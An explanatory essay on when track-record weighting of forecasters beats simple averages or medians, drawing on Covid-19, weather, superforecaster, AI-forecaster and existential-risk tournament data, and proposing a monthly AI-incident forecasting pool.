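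Ray and colleagues later tested a limit on the weight of any one model. A limit of 20% or 30% greatly improved case forecasts that used learned weights, mainly around the peaks of waves. A limit of 10%, which gives all ten selected models equal weight, was too strict. This analysis used past data, so it is weaker evidence than the forward test, but the Hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022.

Another cause of the European failure was that about half of the models covered only a few countries. After the combiner picked the ten best models, many countries had only a few forecasts left. Dropping poor experts can make the average worse if too few forecasts remain.

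The most consistent gain came from replacing the equally weighted mean with an equally weighted median, which doesn't require any record of past performance. The median usually did better, often by a wide margin, because teams occasionally submitted wildly wrong forecasts after software errors or problems with the data. But a lone forecaster who correctly predicts a surge also has little effect on the median.

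Ray and colleagues also warn that health authorities substantially revised some counts, and that a forecaster's ranking could depend on which version the combiner used. A method tested on revised data can appear to perform better than it would have in real use. The same caution applies to AI incident counts if late reports change them.

### Weather several weeks ahead

In *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (2021), Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues studied a case with fewer rounds and a longer wait for outcomes. They combined six models that forecast temperature and rainfall in the western United States, either three to four or five to six weeks ahead. Each year from 2011 to 2020 had only 26 forecasts, and the combiner had to issue two or three more before the outcome of each one was known.

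Their best method, DORM+, keeps a running total for each model of how much better the combiner would have done by following it. It resets negative totals to zero and sets the weights in proportion to the rest. It needs no learning rate and fills in missing results by assuming they resemble the latest known one.

| Task | Error of the best single model | Error of DORM+ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
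| Rainfall, 3–4 weeks | 21.97 | 21.68 | −1.4% |
| Rainfall, 5–6 weeks | 21.99 | 21.84 | −0.7% |
| Temperature, 3–4 weeks | 2.253 | 2.247 | −0.3% |
| Temperature, 5–6 weeks | 2.270 | 2.303 | +1.5% |

Flaspohler and colleagues wanted to match the best model without knowing in advance which one it was, and they came close on every task. Matching the best model is a different aim from beating the simple average, which they describe as competitive here, especially at five to six weeks. DORM+ did better on all four tasks than a more aggressive method and a version that split the record among interleaved copies, which is optimal for delayed outcomes in the worst case.

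The best models were nearly tied. For rainfall three to four weeks ahead, the errors of the top three over the decade differed by less than 0.1%, so no method could have ranked them reliably from 26 forecasts a year. But the same model came last on all four tasks, and DORM+ learned to give it less weight, which was much easier than ranking the top models. Flaspohler and colleagues suspect that DORM+ also benefited from being able to adapt when the best model changed.

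### Economists and geopolitical forecasters

Weights are hard to learn from surveys of economists. Genre and others (2013), cited by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, tried many ways of combining expert forecasts of GDP growth and unemployment and found few that beat the simple average. They used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which is quarterly and began in 1999, so they had at most a few dozen rounds. Many of the forecasts are for a year or more ahead, and participants often skip rounds. In these conditions, a small difference in skill is almost impossible to detect, whether or not the best forecaster keeps changing.

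Records were much more useful in the geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues, who led the winning team, put the top 2% of their first-year forecasters into elite groups. These superforecasters remained more skilled than the others in later years. The team's algorithm gave more weight to people with better records, but it also favoured recent forecasts and pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%, so weighting by record explains only part of the team's success.

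A more recent comparison better isolates the effect of choosing forecasters. On 498 questions about world events, *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier loss of 0.145 for the median of a public survey and 0.111 for the median of a group of superforecasters, even though the survey had about 49 answers per question and the superforecasters only about eight. Each median counts all its members equally, so the lower loss came from choosing better people rather than from weighting them differently, though some of it may also reflect the effort superforecasters put into each question.

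A robust average can help when no forecaster has a record. In the same data, taking the median instead of the mean reduced the public survey's loss from 0.159 to 0.145. For superforecasters, who give fewer wild answers, the loss fell only from 0.112 to 0.111.

### AI forecasts and market prices

AI systems can easily produce many forecasts for the same question. In *AIA Forecaster*, averaging ten runs reduced the Brier loss from 0.1182 to 0.1140, and the median did about equally well. Because all ten runs came from the same system, no run had a lasting advantage that a record could reveal, so equal weights were the natural choice.

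Attempts to judge the runs individually mostly did worse than the mean. When a language model picked the best of the ten, the loss was 0.1191, hardly better than the 0.1199 for a single run in the same test. When it read all ten and wrote its own forecast, the loss was 0.1168. Only a version that ran new searches to settle disagreements beat the mean, with a loss of 0.1125, and its gain came from new information rather than better weights.

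Recalibration helped more than any of these methods. The system's forecasts were too close to 50%, and multiplying the log odds of the mean forecast by √3, a factor taken from earlier theoretical work, reduced the loss from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A correction fitted to a different set of questions gave a loss of 0.1104. The puzzle therefore seems to extend to recalibration, where a reasonable fixed value can beat an estimated one when the new questions differ from the old.

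The same report combines AI forecasts with prediction-market prices, using the weights that minimise the Brier loss. It tests each mixture on questions left out of the fitting. The last column of the table shows roughly how equal weights would have performed, inferred from the reported losses and fitted weights.

| Questions | AI alone | Market alone | Fitted weight on AI | Fitted mixture | Equal weights |
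|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610, from actively traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 33% | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| 76, from an earlier benchmark | 0.075 | 0.097 | 87% | 0.079 | 0.079 |

In both cases, fitting the weights gained almost nothing over a simple average. On the larger set, nearly all of the improvement came from combining two sources that make different mistakes. On the smaller set, the AI system alone did better than either mixture, but the 95% interval for its best weight ran from 42% to 100%, so the data gave little indication of how much weight it should get.

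Which source did better also depended on the questions, with the market ahead on the larger set and the AI system ahead on the smaller one. In a live test in August 2025, the AI system was slightly ahead on the 64 markets that had closed, but that is too few to show which was better. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so weights fitted to these results would now be out of date, even if the questions stayed the same.

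### When a record is worth using

Learned weights beat a simple average when a forecaster's lead lasts longer than it takes to detect. For Covid-19 cases, a lead lasted a few weeks. Four-week-ahead forecasts took four weeks to score, and the 12-week window added to the lag, so the leader was no longer ahead by the time the weights had moved. The best forecaster of electricity demand also changed often, but each day's outcomes arrived in time to be useful for the next forecast.

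The Forecast Hub scored forecasts for more than 50 states and territories every week, but these scores were correlated because an epidemic wave affects many states at once. The number of waves therefore matters more than the number of scores for judging who will recognise the next turning point.

The size of the differences in skill matters as much as the length of the record. Large, lasting differences, like those between superforecasters and the public, show up quickly and justify choosing some forecasters over others. Small differences within a good group rarely justify unequal weights. When the record is short, it is therefore usually best to drop forecasters who are clearly and consistently poor, if enough others remain, and take a simple average or median of the rest.

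A combiner that still learns weights can guard against doing much worse than the simple average by adding that average to the pool as an expert. Suppose the average starts with half the weight and three real experts share the other half equally. Because the regret bound depends on an expert's starting weight, the combiner's total log loss under Bayes' rule can exceed the simple average's by at most ln 2, or 0.69. For the Brier score and the aggregating algorithm, the limit is 0.35, or less than 0.006 a month over five years. But the limit relative to the best real expert rises from 0.55 to 0.90. The safeguard works for any sequence of outcomes, including one in which the best expert changes every month.

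## What the record of AI forecasts allows

Enough AI forecasts now have known outcomes to try the weighting rules on real data. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered questions about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved.

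### Weights from four AI results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group of forecasters gave to four AI results that later occurred. Three are benchmark scores, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

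| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.30 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.47 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.16 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.74 |
| *All four multiplied* | | | *64.7* |

Under Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' by the ratio in the last column. If the two groups start with equal weight, the experts end up with 98.5% of it, a ratio of about 65 to 1. Yet both groups did worse than someone who said 50% every time, whose total log loss would have been 2.8, compared with 6.2 for the experts and 10.4 for the superforecasters.

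A lead of 65 to 1 also overstates the evidence, because the four results largely had the same cause, which was that AI models improved faster than most people expected. Anyone who foresaw this in 2022 would have given all four a higher probability. If the four results count as a single event, the experts' lead should be the typical ratio for one question, which is the fourth root of 64.7, or 2.8. A tempered learning rate of η = 1/4 produces this ratio, giving the experts 74% of the weight and the superforecasters 26%. Someone who counted the results as two independent events would use η = 1/2 and get a lead of 8 to 1.

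Another problem is how the probabilities are defined. Benchmark scores and dates are quantities, so each figure is presumably the chance that the group gave to a result at least as high or as early as the actual one. The outcome then determines which event gets scored, and the score favours anyone who expected fast progress. A forecaster who had absurdly predicted perfect scores on everything by 2023 would have had 100% on all four questions and beaten both groups. A fair test needs thresholds fixed in advance, or a score for the whole range of possible results.

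### What the weights do to estimates of extinction risk

Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives the groups' median estimates of the risk from AI by 2100. For extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000, the median was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median was 12% among the experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters. The table shows the weighted averages.

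| Weighting | Experts' weight | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Log loss, η = 1/4 | 74% | 2.3% | 9.4% |
| Brier loss, η = 2 | 87% | 2.7% | 10.7% |
| Log loss, η = 1 | 98.5% | 3.0% | 11.9% |

Moving from equal weights to the most extreme ones less than doubles the estimate. The choice of pooling method matters about as much. A logarithmic pool gives 1.1% for extinction with equal weights and 1.8% with weights of 74% and 26%. The second figure is almost the same as the plain average of the two groups' estimates.

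Using reciprocal scores as the record lowers the estimate instead. Among the fifth of each group who best predicted other participants' forecasts, the median for extinction was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. The average is 0.16%, about one-eighteenth of the estimate under Bayes' rule. But the subgroup has only 16 superforecasters and five experts. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting one another, which may reflect how often members of a small community talk.

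### The rest of the tournament

The experts' lead disappears over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts forecasting in their own field. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Sensible weights based on the full record are therefore close to equal.

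The experts' lead on AI may partly reflect a habit of expecting rapid change in their own field. On the climate questions, the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but progress was slow and their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32, and the result was 0.01.

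Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. A pool made up only of people would therefore have left out the trend rule, which was one of the best forecasters available.

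The institute also found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was significant. It concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to trust. Because accurate and inaccurate participants held much the same views on long-run risk, giving the accurate ones more weight would hardly change the combined estimate, even if their skill carried over perfectly to long-run questions. Weighting makes a difference only between groups that disagree. AI experts and superforecasters do disagree, but the effect of weighting them by accuracy depends on whether the record consists of four questions or 38.

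### From a good record to a long-run estimate

Anyone who uses the four AI results to favour the experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38% relies on a chain of claims:

1. The experts gave higher probabilities to AI results that later occurred.
2. They did so because they understood AI progress better.
3. Their advantage will last as the technology and the people in each group change.
4. Understanding AI progress helps in judging whether AI will cause extinction.
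5. An advantage over two or three years holds over the rest of the century.

The first claim is true. The second has some support from outside the tournament. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which forecasters predicted scores on benchmarks such as MATH. Superforecasters from the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. These results make luck a less likely explanation for the tournament result, although both tests cover the same few years of unusually fast progress.

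Newer forecasts cast doubt on whether the experts' advantage will last. In a spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters also expected AGI slightly earlier, in 2047, while the experts expected it in 2050. The people and questions differ from those in the earlier comparison, but someone who concluded in 2025 that experts deserved 74% of the weight because they expected fast progress would now be favouring the slower forecast.

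The link between AI progress and extinction is weaker still. In a follow-up survey that Hadshar reports, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, and the experts' was 2%, about nine times as high. When both groups assumed that AGI arrives by 2070, their medians rose to 1% and 6%, a factor of six. When they instead assumed a year in which world output grows by more than 15%, the medians were 1% and 3%, a factor of three. On a logarithmic scale, between half and four fifths of the disagreement remains when both groups assume that advanced AI arrives. The remaining disagreement is about what such AI would do and how people would respond, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about either. Only about 20 experts answered these questions, so the proportions are rough.

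*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. When forecasters agree about the next few years and disagree about the next eighty, no weighting rule can use short-range outcomes to favor one side over the other. Four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, also didn't bring the two sides much closer.

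Nobody has tested the last claim. The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, which will allow a comparison over eight years. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%. A yes answer would multiply the experts' weight relative to superforecasters by nine, while a no answer would reduce it by 8%. Sarma and colleagues call for credibility weights for longer-term AI forecasts, and note that extending weights based on track records to long horizons "remains an open problem".

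The four results justify weighting the experts modestly more on near-term AI capabilities, perhaps 74 to 26, but they give very little reason to apply the same weights to extinction risk.

### Newer panels

Asking questions more often would build up a record sooner only if the questions also resolved soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the general public on AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Each wave covers new topics, and many questions are about 2030 or 2040, so the surveys don't produce outcomes to score every month.

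Some forecasts have become outdated long before their questions resolve. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, matching the 2030 forecast. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so each extra solution adds almost seven points. In the spring 2026 survey, the median forecasts for the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. A model had already reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

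Forecasts in another survey were more accurate on benchmarks. In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to make forecasts for 2025. Most were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
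|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecasts of a higher rating were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. The total Brier loss of these medians is 0.77, slightly worse than the 0.75 from saying 50% each time. Three questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but a group that was nearly right about several benchmarks did no better than chance on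 the questions closest to actual risk. A combiner who wants to forecast incidents should therefore weight forecasters by their record on incident questions rather than benchmark questions.

As in the tournament, forecasters' views about the long run made little difference to their accuracy. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. A fourth question about OpenAI's ratings, on persuasion, never resolved because the company removed that category from its framework in April 2025. Any question that relies on a developer's own classification can go unresolved in this way.

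### AI models as experts

AI models can answer hundreds of questions in a few months, so they build a record much faster than a human panel. It is harder to tell how good the models' forecasts are and how long the record remains valid.

In summer 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reports results from the institute's own benchmark. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and one from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions for the first time.

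Good Judgment, a company that offers superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and updated them little, so the comparison is between new AI systems and an old human result. They also worked mostly alone, and teams of superforecasters do better than individuals. Good Judgment also notes that an earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so top systems may owe part of their success to copying market prices. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

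A contest on Metaculus from January to April 2026 avoids most of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI bots answered the same 99 new questions. The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which were hidden from the bots. Metaculus chose the bots by their record on a separate set of questions, and used each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals won by an average of 1.25 points a question, a margin that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

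On yes-or-no questions, these points are 100 times the difference in log loss. At 20 points a question, Bayes' rule would have given the professionals a 20-to-1 lead after about 15 independent questions. At 1.25 points, the same lead would take about 240 questions. On short-term questions, a combiner therefore has no good reason to give a team of strong AI systems much less weight than a team of human professionals. It had an excellent reason in spring 2025, and a combiner with a long memory would still be giving the AI systems much less weight because of those older results.

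Developers release new models every few months, so an AI forecaster's record is short-lived. Keeping an old model doesn't solve this, because its knowledge goes out of date. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years. It also estimates that new models gain about 0.9 points a month. A model released six months later would then be about 5.4 points better. Detecting that gain with 20-to-1 confidence would take about 55 questions, but a monthly incident forecast provides only six in that time. Testing the new model on old questions is also risky, because it may have learned the answers in training.

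A practical solution is to treat the whole system, including its search tools and instructions, as the expert, and to give a new version its predecessor's weight. The operator can first run both versions on a few dozen short-term questions to check the new one for serious faults. The questions can be about subjects other than AI incidents, though this again assumes that skill carries over between subjects.

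Forecasting bots also resemble one another. The ten leading independent bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Metaculus found that adding bots to the team stopped helping at around ten bots and then made the result worse. Near copies have too much influence when each has its own weight, so it is safer to enter the bots' median forecast in the pool as one expert.

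*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of language models in place of human experts to estimate the probability of claims about cyber misuse, for which no record exists. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Other people can rerun the panel and inspect its reasoning, which is an advantage but doesn't make the estimates accurate. To reach 95% confidence in a small argument with seven parts, each part needs 99.3% confidence. If the true figure for each part is 97%, confidence in the whole argument should be only 81%. By the arithmetic for rare events, distinguishing 99.3% from 97% would take about 230 claims with known outcomes.

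### Signs of faster change

Conditions can change abruptly. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, the month's total would have reached about 1,600, at least eight times the spring level. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

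Suppose a pool had forecast in September whether October would bring more than 400 reports. A rule based on the spring figures would have put the chance near zero, and so would forecasters who relied on those figures. As in the French lockdown, reweighting could not have corrected this shared error.

The pace of AI progress may be changing as well. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right and holds more widely, old records lose their value sooner. Under Wang, Goude and Yao's formula for the best memory length, doubling the speed at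 which the best weights move shortens the memory by a factor of √2, for example from 12 months to eight and a half. A combiner who had expected the best expert to change every 40 months might now plan for 20, and raise the switching rate from 2.5% to 5% a month.

### A monthly incident forecast

Forecasting AI incidents in the coming month is a realistic use of these methods, because outcomes arrive regularly and the experts' records cover the same kind of event.

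The operator first has to choose questions whose answers are not almost certain in advance. One way is to ask separately whether the next month's count will exceed the last quarter's monthly average, one and a half times that average, and twice that average. The two higher thresholds make the forecast sensitive to a jump. The rules should name one tracker, the date on which its count becomes final (for instance, 60 days after the month ends), and a substitute in case the tracker closes or changes its categories.

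The pool could have seven members:

| Member | Starting weight |
|---|---|
| Median of all human and AI forecasts | 50% |
| No-change rule: how often past months exceeded each threshold | 8.3% |
| Trend rule: extends the growth of the last six months | 8.3% |
| Alarm rule: always says 90% | 8.3% |
| Median of AI and security experts | 8.3% |
| Median of superforecasters | 8.3% |
| Median of AI systems | 8.3% |

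The pool includes the simple rules because individual forecasters in the tournament couldn't beat them. The alarm rule will usually be wrong, but it gives the pool a way to respond when every other forecast is too low. The overall median gets half the weight because simple averages are hard to beat.

Log loss is the better scoring rule here because it penalises members who dismiss a rare surge. The operator should limit every forecast to between 2% and 98%, which keeps a member's loss in any month to at most 3.9. Among the prize-winning bots in an earlier Metaculus contest, those with such limits tended to score higher. Because the three thresholds depend on the same count, each member's loss for the month should be the average over the three, not the total. Averaging treats the month as one event, and the guarantee for Fixed Share still holds.

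With a switching rate of 5%, no member falls below 0.8% of the weight. Suppose the no-change rule holds 95% of the weight and gives a 10% chance of passing each threshold when incidents surge past all three. The alarm rule then overtakes it with the third result. Because each count takes 60 days to become final, the change comes about five months after the surge begins. Using provisional counts would be quicker, but the operator would have to correct the weights later.

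If results arrived without delay, the combined forecast's log loss over five years would exceed the overall median's by at most 3.7, or 0.06 a month. It would exceed the log loss of the best sequence that switches members once by at most 10.2. Late results weaken both limits. For comparison, always forecasting 50% would give a total log loss of 41.6.

The operator should start correcting forecasts cautiously. AI systems answer enough questions elsewhere to fit a correction curve, and Metaculus found that Platt scaling reduced bots' Brier loss on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. For the human groups, the operator can wait until about 30 forecasts at a given probability have resolved. Even then, the operator should add the corrected forecasts to the pool and keep the originals.

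Each month the operator should publish, before the outcome is known:

- the exact questions and the rules for resolving them
- every member's forecast, with the version of each AI system
- the weights, the combined forecast and the plain median
- the safeguards that the forecasters assumed, since a warning may lead people to prevent the incidents.

After the outcome, it should add the running losses of the weighted forecast and the median, along with a calibration table that shows how many months each figure is based on. If the weighted forecast's running loss is still higher than the median's after three years, users should go back to the median. Three years of data can't prove that either is better, but the median is simpler and harder to manipulate. Someone also has to keep the system running, and Jackson and colleagues argue that progress in AI risk modelling depends on institutions able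 to maintain and update the models.

The operator should report long-run estimates, such as the 3% and 0.38% for extinction, on a separate page. They should be listed by group, with the number of people in each and their reasons, without applying the monthly forecast's weights.
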